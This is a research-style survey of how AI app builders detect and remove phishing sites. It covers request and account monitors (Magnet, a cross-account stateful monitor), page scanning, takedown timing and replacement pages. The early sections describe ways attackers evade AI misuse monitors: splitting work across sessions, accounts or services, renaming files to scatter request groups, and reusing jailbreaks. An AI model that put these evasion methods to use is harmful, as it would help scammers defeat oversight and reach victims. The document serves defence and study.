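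The researchers measured how often a detector would rank a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where guessing would score 0.5. With the larger of the two models they tried, the score rose from 0.71 when the detector judged requests separately to 0.86 when it judged users. This took only one extra model call per request. Saving the most suspicious requests worked better than saving the latest ones, because harmless requests could push important evidence out of a short recent history. But large numbers of harmless requests still increased false alarms.

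Isak and Dressman's monitor, Magnet, records what the AI has produced and ignores what the user claims to want. Experts first list the capabilities that each type of attack requires. After each session, a language model marks any that the AI's output has supplied, and those marks stay on the account permanently. The monitor flags the account once it has enough marks for any one type of attack. Harmless sessions and repeated steps add no new marks.

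In a balanced test of 336 cases, Magnet caught 75% of the attacks, compared with 45% for a monitor that judged each session separately. About 95% of what each one flagged was a real attack. Magnet can only recognise attacks that the experts have already broken down into parts, so it could miss a new type of scam.

Permanent marks could also cause problems on an app builder. A web design agency might make sign-in pages, mailing tools and payment forms for a dozen clients, and its account would then have marks for every capability on a list of those used for phishing. The operator could require the marks to come from the same project, but a criminal could then divide the work between projects. Letting old marks expire would help the agency, but a criminal could wait for them to expire between requests.

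An account's history can help detect abuse even when its content looks innocent. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) studied 2,432 Twitter accounts and found that account history alone identified bots about as well as history and text combined. The result held after the researchers rewrote the bots' posts to resemble human writing. However, a phishing page may come from an account only a few minutes old, with almost no history to examine.

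### Monitors for linked accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built to catch attacks spread across many accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a request is suspicious enough, or enough evidence has accumulated across its group, a language model reviews the related conversations together.

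The team hid hacking attacks in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor detected 81–87% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read one conversation at a time detected 75% of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 2.7%. The grouped reviews were rare enough that about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

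The results were weaker when there were 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The new monitor then detected 66% of attacks and the ordinary one 55%, both at a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. If 0.5% of an app builder's conversations were malicious, there would be 199 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

Brown and colleagues also had six people attack the monitor over two months. The attackers found that changing file names or vocabulary could scatter related requests across several groups, so the team made the monitor search more than one group at a time. The monitor also caught people who reused similar jailbreaks under different accounts. Grouping by similarity might be less informative on an app builder, since thousands of honest customers ask for nearly the same sign-in page.

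### The limits of a longer memory

A monitor that tracks each account separately can't connect a user's earlier requests to a new account. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through details that are harder to change, such as payment cards, device fingerprints and IP addresses. But free users of an app builder have no payment card on file, and an IP address can link strangers who share an office or university network.

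Dividing a harmful project among services defeats even a monitor that links accounts perfectly. In its 2025 report, Anthropic notes that it can see only how people use Claude. Similarly, an app builder can't tell whether a customer wrote scam messages with a chatbot or plans to collect stolen data through another company. Companies could share warnings about abusive users, but that would mean sharing customer information too.

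When a user copies a project within the same service, as users could do with the UPS page, the copy's conversation doesn't include the requests that produced the original. An operator could close much of this gap by attaching the risk record to the project and to every copy. Code uploaded from elsewhere has no such record, so the operator would have to examine the code itself.

Longer memory also affects the privacy of honest customers. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". They tested monitors on conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most models, the monitors that focused on the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these conversations. Someone who made a dubious request and gave up after a refusal could therefore come under human review.

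An operator can store less. Magnet needs only a list of marks for each account, so it could work without keeping old conversations. But a human reviewer would find it hard to judge an appeal from the marks alone, and the customer would find it hard to challenge them.

### Why splitting doesn't hide the finished page

A phishing page has to imitate a real site convincingly and collect what visitors type. The user may have built it with one message or many, from several accounts, or by copying someone else's project, but the imitation and the data collection still have to work together when a victim opens the page. A scan examines the finished page, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the requests behind it.

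Isak and Dressman similarly distinguish the attacks they studied from attacks on shared software. In the attacks they studied, only the attacker had all the pieces assembled, so the defender had to work out their combined purpose. With shared software, the defender controls the code, and a reviewer can examine all the changes together. An app builder that hosts its users' sites has the same advantage, because the finished site is on its own servers.

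The scan can still misclassify the page, but splitting the project into separate requests doesn't make that more likely. To avoid the scan, a user has to hide something on the page or assemble the pieces on another company's servers.

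## Scanning and removing published sites

A post-deployment scan starts with a list of sites to inspect. The operator of an AI app builder can draw it from its own records, because it assigns the addresses and knows when each project last changed. On Lovable, visitors get the same copy of a project until the owner publishes again, so the company could scan each new version promptly and rescan older ones less often. It would still have to rescan them because a page can load text or pictures from a database, and those can change without the owner publishing again.

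### Collecting evidence from a page

The scanner next needs the page as a visitor sees it. Many AI-built sites send the browser a program that builds the page, so the file at the address may contain almost no readable text. An automated browser can run that program, wait for the page to appear and save this rendered page. It can also take a screenshot and record which other servers the page contacts.

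The scanner then looks for warning signs. Most have innocent explanations too, so one sign is rarely enough to justify a takedown.

| Where the scanner looks | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Address | A company's name in an address the company doesn't own | A reseller, a fan site or a designer's draft |
| Code | A form that asks for a card number and a text-message code | An online shop with its own payment page |
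| Text | A brand's name beside a password box | A button for signing in with Google |
| Logo | A bank's logo on a page outside the bank's own site | A news article or a price comparison |
| Form destination | Contents that go to a chat channel | A small business that takes orders by chat |

The fake UPS page had several of these signs. According to Proofpoint, the page's address included the project's name, "ups-flow-harvester", which alone could have prompted a closer look.

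A scoring program combines the signs. It might add a fixed number of points for each one, or use a model trained on earlier staff decisions. The operator can set two thresholds. Sites that score below the lower one stay up, sites above the higher one come down automatically, and a person reviews the rest.

The lower threshold largely determines how much work the staff have. Suppose users publish or change 20,000 sites a day, 100 of them malicious, and the scanner flags 90% of the malicious sites and 1% of the legitimate ones. It would flag 289 sites, 199 of them legitimate. At five minutes per site, reviewing all 289 would take about 24 hours of staff time every day. Removing the clearest cases automatically would shorten the queue, but nobody would catch a mistaken removal until the customer complained.

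### Review, takedown and the search for copies

A reviewer needs the screenshot, the form fields, the destination of the data and the account's history. Permission to use the brand is often the hardest thing to verify, because the page itself can't prove it. In August 2025, Andriushchenko said that Lovable's staff had taken down more than 300 sites in the previous two weeks. He didn't say how many they had reviewed and left online, so the number is weak evidence of how accurately sites were flagged.

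To take a site down, the host stops serving it at its address. If the page stored passwords in a database that the builder supplies, the operator also has to lock the database, or the owner can still collect what victims typed. The operator must remove shared previews too. It may then suspend the account, because otherwise the owner could publish the same project again within minutes.

Finally, the operator can search its other projects for copies. After Proofpoint reported its findings in 2025, Lovable matched them to a group of phishing sites its staff had already found and to some that were new to them. Lovable removed one group of several hundred domains that same week. One outside report can therefore lead to many removals if the host can connect the sites to each other.

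Code matching works well against traditional phishing kits. Ji and colleagues cite earlier research in which 90% of kits shared at least 90% of their code with another kit. AI-generated pages may be harder to match. In Hackread's *Hackers Exploit Vercel GenAI to Mass-Produce Convincing Phishing Sites*, researchers point out that criminals can quickly replace a removed page and the AI makes a slightly different version each time.

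The pages may still look alike. When Ji and colleagues grouped very similar screenshots from each model, 73% of the pages fell into the largest groups. An operator could use a screenshot of a removed page to look for similar ones. Legitimate sign-in pages made with the same model might also match, but the study didn't include any. If two pages sent stolen data to the same place, such as a Telegram channel, that would be stronger evidence of a link than a shared layout. But this check wouldn't connect the UPS page to a copy whose new owner had entered different Telegram details.

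### Hosts and outside scanners

A company that hosts a site has its source code, including any part that runs on the server. An outside scanner gets only what the server sends to a browser. If a form sends its contents to a program on the server, the scanner can record that transfer but can't follow the data further. The host can read the program to find out where the data goes next.

The host can also consider which account published a page. A bank's sign-in page is more suspicious coming from an account opened ten minutes ago than from an agency that has built financial websites for years, though the two pages may look identical to an outsider.

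Some builders produce code that outsiders struggle to interpret. In *Bubble*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, Dedenok (2026) describes the code behind a malicious Bubble app as a "massive jumble" that even an expert has to study closely to understand. He says automated analysis is likely to classify such a site as harmless. Bubble itself stores the project as its owner assembled it in the visual editor, so it should be able to work out what the app does without analyzing the generated code.

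Hosts lack some evidence that outsiders have. An email security company can connect a page to the messages that advertise it, as in the UPS case, and can follow a campaign across several hosts.

Guardio's work for Lovable falls between these two positions, since Lovable supplies the new sites and Guardio doesn't have to find them. But the companies' announcement doesn't mention access to source code or account data, so the engine may have only the public page to analyze.

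### Cloudflare's automated system

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and it also hosts some sites. *How Cloudflare is using automation to tackle phishing head on* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes how the company automated most of its responses to phishing reports. Until 2024, its investigators read each complaint and looked at the reported site themselves, which became unsustainable as the number of reports grew.

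When someone reports an address, the automated system's scanner opens it and collects the rendered page, its network requests and other attributes of the site. Cloudflare's own classifiers assess the page and its resources, while threat feeds and site-category tools show whether any part of it is already known to be malicious. Rules then use this evidence to recommend a decision on the report and an action against the site. When the result is inconclusive, investigators review the evidence in a purpose-built interface and decide.

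Cloudflare based the rules on how its investigators had handled similar reports and on patterns of abuse it had observed. This lets a host apply its staff's experience to far more cases, but any mistakes the staff made consistently may carry over into the rules. A new app builder would have fewer past decisions to base rules on.

Cloudflare says that some abuse reports are honest mistakes and others are deliberate attempts to misuse the process, for example to get a legitimate site taken down. Its rules therefore have to let it dismiss reports as well as act on them.

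| | First half of 2024 | Second half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports resolved automatically | 37% | 78% |
| Median time to act on reports about hosted phishing | 3.4 days | Under an hour |

Cloudflare attributes the large improvement in speed to the new system. The figures are much less useful for judging accuracy. A resolved report could be one that the system dismissed, so 78% is not the share of reports that led to a removal, and Cloudflare doesn't publish how often the automated decisions were wrong. The median also doesn't show how long the slowest actions took, and some may have taken much longer.

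This system starts only after someone reports a page. An AI app builder could run the same steps on its own list of new sites and also use the source code and account history as evidence.

### Daily scans and scans at publication

Lovable introduced daily scans in July 2025. If users publish evenly around the clock, a page waits an average of 12 hours for its first check. Repeated scans also let staff apply new detection rules to older sites. If staff learn that a certain form belongs to a phishing campaign, the next day's scan can find every copy still online.

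A scan at publication happens much sooner but has less evidence to use, because the site has no visitors or complaints yet and its address has no history. Guardio says older tools often miss new threats because they depend on an address's reputation, whereas its own engine can detect abuse when a site is created.

CTech's *Vibe coding unicorn Lovable and Israel's Guardio partner* (2025) reported that Lovable could use the engine to block harmful sites before they were published, though Guardio's own announcement leaves the timing unclear. Finishing the check before publication makes honest users wait, while running it alongside publication leaves the page briefly public. A gap of a few minutes may do little harm if the criminal hasn't yet sent out the link.

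Guardio also says that Lovable is "preventing millions of harmful site visits" as a result. This is a company's claim about its own product, and the announcement includes no data to support it. Nobody can observe a visit that didn't happen, so the number must be an estimate. To check it, an outsider would need to know:

- how many sites Lovable removed because of Guardio's verdicts, and over what period
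- how many of those sites a reviewer confirmed as malicious
- how many visits each site had received before its removal
- how the companies estimated the visits that would have followed.

Lovable could measure part of this directly by counting the requests its servers receive when people click links to a removed page. Leaving out requests from search engines and security scanners, the count would show how many people tried to reach the page after its removal. It would be close to zero for a site that Lovable caught before its owner had sent any messages, so for those sites the companies would have to base their estimate on visits to similar sites that the scan had missed. Even a sound estimate would apply only to Lovable, because a criminal whose page is removed may put another one on a different service.

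After the partnership began, Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (May 2026) reported that the security company Red Access had found phishing sites built with Lovable that impersonated Bank of America, FedEx, Trader Joe's and McDonald's. Lovable said it had started to review and remove them. The article doesn't give the number of sites or their publication dates, so it shows that the checks missed some sites but not what proportion.

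### Reports from outsiders

Outside reports help find sites that automated scans have missed. Lovable asks people to email the site's address, a description of the problem and evidence such as screenshots. A company reporting an imitation of its own brand must also send its official address and proof that it owns the brand. These help show which site is genuine, which a scanner often can't determine. Replit accepts reports by email or through a button on its site that sends them to staff for review.

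The address is the most important part of a report. Red Access had also found thousands of apps that exposed sensitive corporate data, but Lovable told Axios that one report it received lacked the addresses or technical details it needed to investigate. Base44, another AI app builder, made a similar complaint.

In a case from October 2026, Hunter Schwartz of Aikido Security looked into DeepSite, an AI website builder on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and small web apps. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Hackers used Hugging Face’s AI site builder* that Aikido found 42 phishing pages there imitating Microsoft, PayPal and 26 other brands. According to *Reputation Radar #22* (2026), a newsletter from the security company Reput.io, Aikido reported the pages on 16 October, and all of them were paused or offline by 29 October. Relying on outsiders helped in this case, but the pages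 might have stayed up longer if a researcher had not chosen to look.

DeepSite had generated 29 of the 42 pages, so a perfect prompt-time check on DeepSite could have stopped at most 29. A scan of everything on the host could have covered all 42, because a host can inspect any page, whichever tool made it.

### A test of a logo detector

Scanners that work from screenshots often look for logos. Ji and colleagues tested one such scanner, Phishpedia, on the 28,121 AI-generated login pages from their PhishGen study and on pages from 64 phishing kits. It flagged 15.5% of the AI-generated pages and 53.1% of the kit pages.

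Most of the difference comes from missing logos. A kit usually includes the company's real logo as an image file, whereas the models tried to recreate logos in code and mostly failed. An automated tool recognised the right logo on 42.2% of the kits' pages but only 18.2% of the AI-generated ones, although the brand's name was almost equally common on both.

Adding up the results by brand gives a more detailed picture. The figures for AI-generated pages leave out requests that contained the word "phishing".

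| Brand | AI pages with a recognised logo | AI pages flagged | Kits with a recognised logo | Kits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 18.3% | 15.8% | 6 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| Facebook | 37.7% | 33.1% | 16 of 26 | 14 of 26 |
| PayPal | 24.2% | 11.0% | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Wells Fargo | 0% | 10.6% | 0 of 19 | 9 of 19 |

For Amazon and Facebook, Phishpedia flagged roughly as many pages as had a recognisable logo. But Phishpedia depends on logos, and it flagged nine Wells Fargo kits on which Google's image-recognition service had found none. Google's service probably failed to recognise the bank's logo, so the true share of AI-generated pages with a logo may be somewhat higher than 18.2%.

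A recognisable logo didn't guarantee detection. Llama 4 put one on 44.3% of its PayPal pages, but Phishpedia flagged only 1.9% of them. Detection was high, though, when a model copied logos well. GPT 4.1 did so on 84.6% of its Facebook pages, and Phishpedia flagged 87.5%.

The 15.5% figure may understate how well the detector works in practice. The study counts GPT 5's generic login pages as misses, although they would fool few people. GPT 4.1 made the most convincing pages in the study, and Phishpedia caught more of them than of any other model's. But many of the missed pages named the brand in plain text, which is enough to fool some victims. The test also included no legitimate pages, so it doesn't show how often Phishpedia would flag an honest site.

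Pages from an app builder might contain logos more often than the pages in the study. When the researchers attached a screenshot of the real site, about 30% of the pages had a recognisable logo, compared with 6–16% when they attached no screenshot. A user of a builder that accepts image files could upload the logo itself.

### Pages that only lead elsewhere

Some malicious pages show visitors something harmless, then send them to a phishing site on another company's servers. The first page doesn't imitate another site or contain a form, so a scanner that checks only that page may find nothing wrong.

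A common version is a fake CAPTCHA, a page that imitates the tests websites use to check that a visitor is human. The security company Trend Micro first observed these pages in January 2025, with sharp increases from February to April and in August. It counted 52 on Vercel, 43 on Lovable and three on Netlify, another web hosting service, that year. Victims usually arrived from an email about a password reset or a change of address. Once they solved the puzzle, the page sent them to the phishing site. An automated scanner would not get past the puzzle to the password form.

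The counts don't show which service has the worst problem, because Trend Micro doesn't say how many sites it examined on each one, and Vercel hosts many sites that people built without its AI tool. A small number of pages can also have many victims. In February 2025, Proofpoint observed a single campaign that sent hundreds of thousands of messages and affected more than 5,000 organisations. It used Lovable pages with a maths puzzle to lead people to a fake Microsoft sign-in page.

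The Bubble app that Dedenok described in March 2026 worked in a similar way. Its only real function was to forward visitors to an imitation of Microsoft's sign-in window on a different site, which had its own verification check. The phishing email linked to an address on bubble.io, which security filters tend to treat as a legitimate, long-established site. Dedenok thinks it highly likely that at least one service selling phishing tools now offers this method ready-made.

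Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two more examples in May 2025. Criminals had used an AI website builder to make promotional pages that linked to password-stealing sites elsewhere. The builder let people publish without verifying an email address or phone number, so its operator would have had little evidence from the account to consider alongside the page's content.

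Scanning can catch some of these pages. Guardio says its engine detects "bridge pages", which conceal the malicious site behind them, but it publishes no detection rate. A host can also check the outside addresses in its projects' code against a blocklist, though this fails when the destination is too new to be listed. Honest sites also forward visitors, for instance when a business has changed its web address, so a host can't remove every page that does it.

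When an app builder's operator takes down a page that forwards visitors to a phishing site, links to that page in messages criminals have already sent stop working. The phishing site stays online with its own host, and other links can still lead victims to it. The operator can report the site to that host but can't remove it.

### Changes after the scan and exported code

A scan checks a page only as it is when the scan runs. An owner may publish a harmless-looking page and change it later, or an attacker may take over an honest customer's account and alter a site that passed every earlier check. Scanning each new version covers changes that have to be published. Content loaded from a database or another website can change without a new version, so the operator has to rescan at intervals, and a malicious change can stay online until the next scan.

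The builder's scan does not cover exported code once it runs on another company's servers. The new host can scan the code, but without the account history or the requests that produced it. Email filters and browser protection can still block the page because they check links to any host.

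## Detection delay and the life of a campaign

A takedown protects only people who have not yet reached the page. If 70% of a campaign's victims have already entered their card details when the host removes the site, the takedown can prevent at most 30% of the harm. The share of harm prevented is 1 − F(D), where D is the detection delay (the time from publication to removal) and F(D) is the share of victims who have arrived by then. The formula counts all victims equally and assumes that the criminals don't put up a replacement site.

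When an operator's own scan finds the page, D has four parts:

- the wait for the next scan
- the automated analysis
- the wait for a member of staff to review the result
- the removal itself.

Analysis is usually quick. *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that explores a suspicious site by clicking its buttons and filling in its forms. It reaches a verdict in a median of 44 seconds. Removal can also be fast when the host controls the server. Most of the delay therefore comes from the gap between scans and from human review. Review may take minutes during the day and much longer if nobody works at night.

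### An example with a 21-hour campaign

If victims arrive evenly over the 21 hours after publication and the scan recognises every malicious page, each hour of delay exposes just under 5% of the victims. A scan at publication followed by one hour of review would then prevent 20/21 of the harm, or about 95%.

With a daily scan, the result depends on when the criminal publishes. A page that goes up just before the scan comes down almost at once, while one that goes up just afterwards waits 24 hours, by which time the campaign is over. If criminals publish evenly around the clock, the wait w can be anything from 0 to 24 hours, and waits longer than 21 hours prevent nothing. The average share prevented, with instant removal after the scan, is:

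(1/24) × ∫₀²¹ (1 − w/21) dw = 10.5/24 ≈ 44%

If staff take four hours to review each page, only pages that wait less than 17 hours come down before the campaign ends. The share falls to 17² / (2 × 21 × 24), or about 29%. Putting the average delay of 16 hours into the formula would give 24%, which is too low because the formula counts a removal after the campaign ends as worse than no removal.

No scan catches every malicious page, so the result has to be multiplied by the share it does catch. The last column below assumes 70% for illustration.

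| When the scan runs | Time from scan to removal | Harm prevented if it recognises every page | Harm prevented if it recognises 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | None | 44% | 31% |
| Once a day | Four hours | 29% | 20% |
| Every six hours | Four hours | 67% | 47% |
| At publication | Four hours | 81% | 57% |
| At publication | One hour | 95% | 67% |

An operator that scans daily and takes four hours to review would gain far more by scanning every six hours than by abolishing the review. With the more frequent scans, it could more than double the harm it prevents and still have a person do the review.

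Speed can also make up for a weaker detector. A scan at publication with one hour of review has to recognise only 30% of malicious pages to prevent as much harm as a daily scan that recognises all of them but needs four hours of review. The logo detector Phishpedia fell below that level in the PhishGen study, where it flagged 15.5% of AI-generated pages. That rate would cap the harm prevented at 15.5%, however fast the operator acted. A later scan with better rules might catch the pages that the first one missed, but a 21-hour campaign would be over before a scan the next day.

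### Where the 21 hours come from

The figure is an average that Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured in *Sunrise to Sunset*. Many phishing pages load logos or scripts from the real company's servers, or send victims on to its real site at the end, so the company's own logs record some of the visits. The researchers worked with a large financial company to compare its logs from October 2018 to September 2019 with lists of known phishing addresses, and found traffic from 404,628 phishing addresses.

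Some visitors' browsers also carried an identifier from an earlier visit to the real site. The company could match these visitors to customer accounts and see which accounts criminals later broke into or used for fraud. The timeline counts only these customers, whom the page had probably deceived, and leaves out visitors who looked and left.

On average, the first victim arrived 8 hours and 44 minutes before a phishing page's address appeared in a phishing feed, and the last arrived 12 hours and 26 minutes after, a span of about 21 hours. Another visitor, probably the criminal testing the page, usually came about an hour before the first victim.

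Browser warnings cut the damage after detection, but they took time to reach everyone. An hour after detection, the pages were still 72% as effective as before. After two hours this had fallen to 44%, and after about seven hours to below 10%.

About 63% of victims had arrived by the time of detection, whereas an even flow would have brought 41%. A simple model of this early peak has 63% of victims arriving in the first nine hours and the rest over the next 12.

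The time between publication and the first victim also matters, because the formula measures delay from publication. If a criminal publishes a page and sends the first message six hours later, the first six hours of detection delay harm no one. The next table gives recalculated results for the three main cases, again with a scan that recognises every page.

| Check | Even arrivals | Early peak | Even arrivals, starting six hours after publication |
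|---|---|---|---|
| Daily scan, instant removal | 44% | 35% | 68% |
| Daily scan, four hours of review | 29% | 21% | 52% |
| Scan at publication, one hour of review | 95% | 93% | 100% |

Slow checks lose the most effectiveness when harm peaks early, and they benefit most if the criminal waits between publishing the page and sending the messages. With a wait of a full day, a daily scan with four hours of review would prevent about 98% of the harm. But the criminal can shorten the wait by sending the messages as soon as the page is live.

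Complaints often arrive too late as well. Oest and colleagues found that the first report from a recipient came an average of 9.6 hours after a campaign's first email. Under the early-peak model, a host that acted as soon as this report arrived would prevent about 35% of the harm, the same as a daily scan with instant removal.

The campaigns also varied widely in size, which the averages don't show. When the researchers grouped addresses by domain, the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of visits from known customers. An operator could remove nearly all malicious pages within an hour and still prevent little harm if it missed the few that drew most of the victims. To measure the harm its takedowns prevent, the operator would have to weight each page by its number of visitors.

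The study is old and covers only one company's customers. It also provides little evidence about website builders, because only 0.79% of the addresses were on free subdomains, the kind of address builders give their users. But three of the 20 largest campaigns used free subdomains, and one of them drew 49,627 visits from known customers in one day.

Some losses can still be prevented when a takedown comes late. Fraudulent transactions occurred an average of 5.19 days after the victim's visit, and the researchers reported tens of thousands of visits to the company so that it could secure the accounts. The formula doesn't account for losses prevented this way.

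### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Most newer studies record how long a phishing site stays online, which may be much longer or shorter than the period in which it would have attracted victims. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) checked 286,237 phishing addresses every 30 minutes. The median site went offline after 5.46 hours, but the mean was 54 hours because some lasted for weeks. The median was 1.76 hours for pages imitating the US Postal Service and 8.68 hours for those imitating Facebook.

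Lee and colleagues measured each page's life from when its address appeared in the database of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association. They treat the time before that as minimal and cite the 2020 study in support. But that study found that nearly nine hours passed, and most victims were caught, before detection. If detection still takes that long, a typical page would last less than a day in total, so 21 hours remains a plausible length for a short campaign. Some pages last much longer, so the figure is a poor guide to longer campaigns.

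*INFERMAL* (2025) found even shorter lives. Its researchers reported 768 phishing domains to registrars, the companies that sell domain names. These domains stayed up for an average of 70 minutes, and none lasted more than about 18 hours. Domains the team hadn't reported lasted an average of 61 minutes, so registrars may already have been acting on other warnings. If all of a site's victims on an app builder visited within an hour, a scan at publication with one hour of review would prevent nothing. However, the domains' short lives probably reflect fast removal, and the same pages might have kept attracting victims if registrars had left them up.

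How quickly a reported site goes offline depends heavily on the type of scam. In October 2026, Kaur and colleagues found 4,042 scam sites and immediately reported them to their hosts. Within a week, 80.5% of the sites impersonating banks and card companies had gone offline, with a median time of 40 hours, compared with 30.9% of the online shopping scams, with a median of 138 hours. A bank campaign that lasts 21 hours would be over well before a removal at 40 hours. A fake shop that attracted customers evenly for 30 days would still lose about 81% of them if its host removed it after 138 hours.

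*Tracking What Works* (2026), a study of infostealers (programs that steal saved passwords from a victim's computer), comes close to measuring 1 − F(D) directly. It counted infections before and after its system discovered each campaign. On average, 43.5% of infections came after discovery when the bait was software, and 29.9% when it was related to gaming. Instant removal at discovery could have prevented at most these shares of infections. They are similar to the 37% of phishing victims who arrived after detection in the 2020 study, although the crimes are different.

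*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025), which examined 690,502 phishing domains over 39 months, reports much longer delays. The median time to detection was 42.4 days overall, 16.3 days for domains that criminals had registered for phishing, and 86 days for hacked sites. These figures should not be used as D because they are measured from the domain's registration. A criminal may leave a new domain unused for weeks. The owner of a hacked site may have registered the domain years before the phishing page appeared, which helps explain the longer median for those sites.

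Lim and colleagues also found that domains stayed registered for an average of 11.5 days after detection. A domain can stay registered after the phishing page on it is gone, so victims may not have been able to reach the page for that long. The study also excluded website builders' domains, so it is a poor guide to how quickly an AI app builder's scan works. The same caution applies to *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), which found that domains in scam text messages had a median life of 118 days.

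### Phishing on free website builders

Older drag-and-drop website builders are a closer comparison, because they also host users' pages on shared domains. Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh (2022) studied 17 of them, including Weebly, Wix and Google Sites, in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains*. The revised version covers November 2022 to May 2023.

Their system, FreePhish, scanned new posts on Twitter and Facebook every ten minutes and used a classifier to identify phishing pages. It found 31,405 on the builders. The researchers compared these with the same number of self-hosted phishing pages, which had their own domains. They also checked Google Safe Browsing, the list of dangerous addresses that Chrome, Safari and Firefox use. The times below cover only the pages that Google listed or the host removed.

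| | Pages on free builders | Self-hosted pages |
|---|---|---|
| Listed by Google Safe Browsing | 18.4% | 74.2% |
| Median time to listing | 6 hours 1 minute | 51 minutes |
| Removed by the host | 29.4% | 77.5% |
| Median time to removal | 9 hours 43 minutes | 3 hours 47 minutes |

The headline percentages don't match the study's own breakdown. Weighting each builder's results by its number of pages gives about 45% for Safe Browsing and 34% for removal by the host. According to the text, Google had listed about 31% of the builder pages within 24 hours, already more than the headline 18.4%. Pages on builders fared better than self-hosted ones in every version of the figures, but the gap may be much smaller than the table suggests.

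The differences between builders are more useful. Saha Roy and colleagues measured time from when the link appeared on social media, which is close to when victims could begin to arrive, so the formula fits these figures better than most. The last column below multiplies each removal rate by 1 − D/21, which assumes that every removal took the median time and that victims arrived evenly over 21 hours.

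| Builder | Phishing pages found | Removed | Median time to removal | Rough share of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wix | 2,338 | 64.6% | 2 hours 16 minutes | 58% |
| 000webhost | 5,934 | 59.0% | 45 minutes | 57% |
| Weebly | 7,031 | 58.6% | 1 hour 39 minutes | 54% |
| Blogspot | 3,156 | 8.5% | 6 hours 51 minutes | 6% |
| Google Sites | 2,247 | 7.8% | 12 hours 22 minutes | 3% |
| GitHub's github.io | 942 | 9.2% | 20 hours 34 minutes | Under 1% |
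| WordPress | 786 | 5.1% | 20 hours 50 minutes | Under 1% |

The top three could improve further mainly by finding more pages. Cutting 000webhost's 45-minute removal time to zero would add only about two percentage points. At the other end, GitHub and WordPress were slow and incomplete in removing pages.

The researchers reported every page to its builder, so these figures partly measure how well each company handled complaints. The top three usually replied, followed up and removed the user's account as well as the site, while WordPress answered none of the reports. The figures might understate a builder's performance if it finds pages with its own scans, or overstate it if the builder relies on outside reports.

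### Why shared domains slow detection

Security companies often look for new phishing sites in certificate logs. A website needs a certificate to offer an encrypted connection, and public logs record new certificates and the domains they cover. A criminal's new domain therefore usually appears in the logs soon after it is set up. On all 17 builders, users' sites shared the builder's existing certificate, so a new phishing page had no log entry of its own. Kaur and colleagues found their 4,042 scam sites through certificate logs, so their sample probably left out most pages on services of this kind.

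A shared domain also makes a new page look old. Many detectors treat a recently registered domain as a warning sign. In a sample of builder-hosted phishing pages, the median domain age was 13.7 years, because the records gave the age of the builder's domain. For self-hosted phishing pages the median was 71 days.

Search engines don't help much either. Google had indexed only 4.1% of an earlier set of about 25,000 phishing pages on builders, and 44.7% of the pages contained an instruction not to index them. Detectors that compare code also have trouble, because legitimate and malicious sites often start from the same template. On Weebly, the median code similarity between phishing and legitimate pages was 79.4%.

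Even after someone confirms that a page is malicious, blocking the builder's whole domain would also block its honest customers' sites. So a blocklist has to include the individual page's address, and a registrar can't suspend the domain to remove one page.

Most of these obstacles affect only outsiders, because an AI app builder has its own list of new sites and can use the account's age instead of the domain's. Similar code is a problem for the builder too.

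### What replacement pages do to the formula

Criminals often expect to lose pages. *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises an October 2026 report by Akamai, a company that delivers and protects web traffic. One scam used more than 1,200 look-alike .shop domains that shared a single IP address, code and payment pages. In a similar ticket scam, several sites sent victims' details to one collection system, so losing one site left the rest of the operation intact. Akamai found that shared kits, hosting and payment systems let criminals replace a removed site within hours.

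Replacing a removed page helps criminals most when they can redirect existing links to the new one. If an email links directly to a page that the host has removed, anyone who clicks finds nothing, and the criminals have to send new messages. But Oest and colleagues found that only 4% of the phishing emails they could match to a page contained that page's own address. The links in the others went through at least one redirect, and whoever controls the redirect can point it at the replacement.

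Suppose that victims keep arriving evenly, the host removes each page after D hours, and the criminals need R hours to put up the next one. Each cycle then lasts D + R hours, and victims are safe for R of them. Over a long campaign, the share of harm prevented is no longer 1 − F(D) but:

R / (D + R)

If criminals take three hours to replace a removed page, a host that removes each page after one hour prevents 75% of the harm, and a host that takes 16 hours prevents about 16%. If the criminals have the next page ready in advance, the replacement time is zero and even the fastest takedowns prevent no harm. The host would still record each page as removed after an hour, even though the removals had prevented nothing.

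In the 2020 study, a typical attack lasted 21 hours, but when the researchers grouped addresses by domain, the average campaign lasted 13.55 days. The largest campaign ran for 259 days on a single hacked domain and drew more than 145,000 visits from known customers. As the researchers reported addresses from the largest campaigns, the criminals moved to new subdomains or paths before the reported addresses appeared on browser blocklists.

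If a campaign lasts 13.55 days because the criminals keep replacing its pages, removing one page doesn't end it. Putting 13.55 days into the original formula would then overstate the benefit of slow scans. A daily scan with four hours of review, for example, would appear to prevent 95% of the harm.

A phishing cluster can continue for years even when its individual sites are short-lived. *A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities* (2026) started from one fake university sign-in page and searched for others that looked like it. The matches went back to 2020, although individual sites were often active for only a few days. The cluster had targeted 14% of all German universities.

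An operator can prevent more of a campaign by finding replacement pages faster than it found the original. If the first page takes 16 hours to remove but the operator recognises each copy within an hour of publication, the share prevented rises from about 16% to 75% for the rest of the campaign, again assuming three hours between pages. Lovable removed several hundred linked domains within a week of Proofpoint's findings. That was too late to stop any 21-hour campaign among them, but it could have prevented the same pages from being used in new campaigns.

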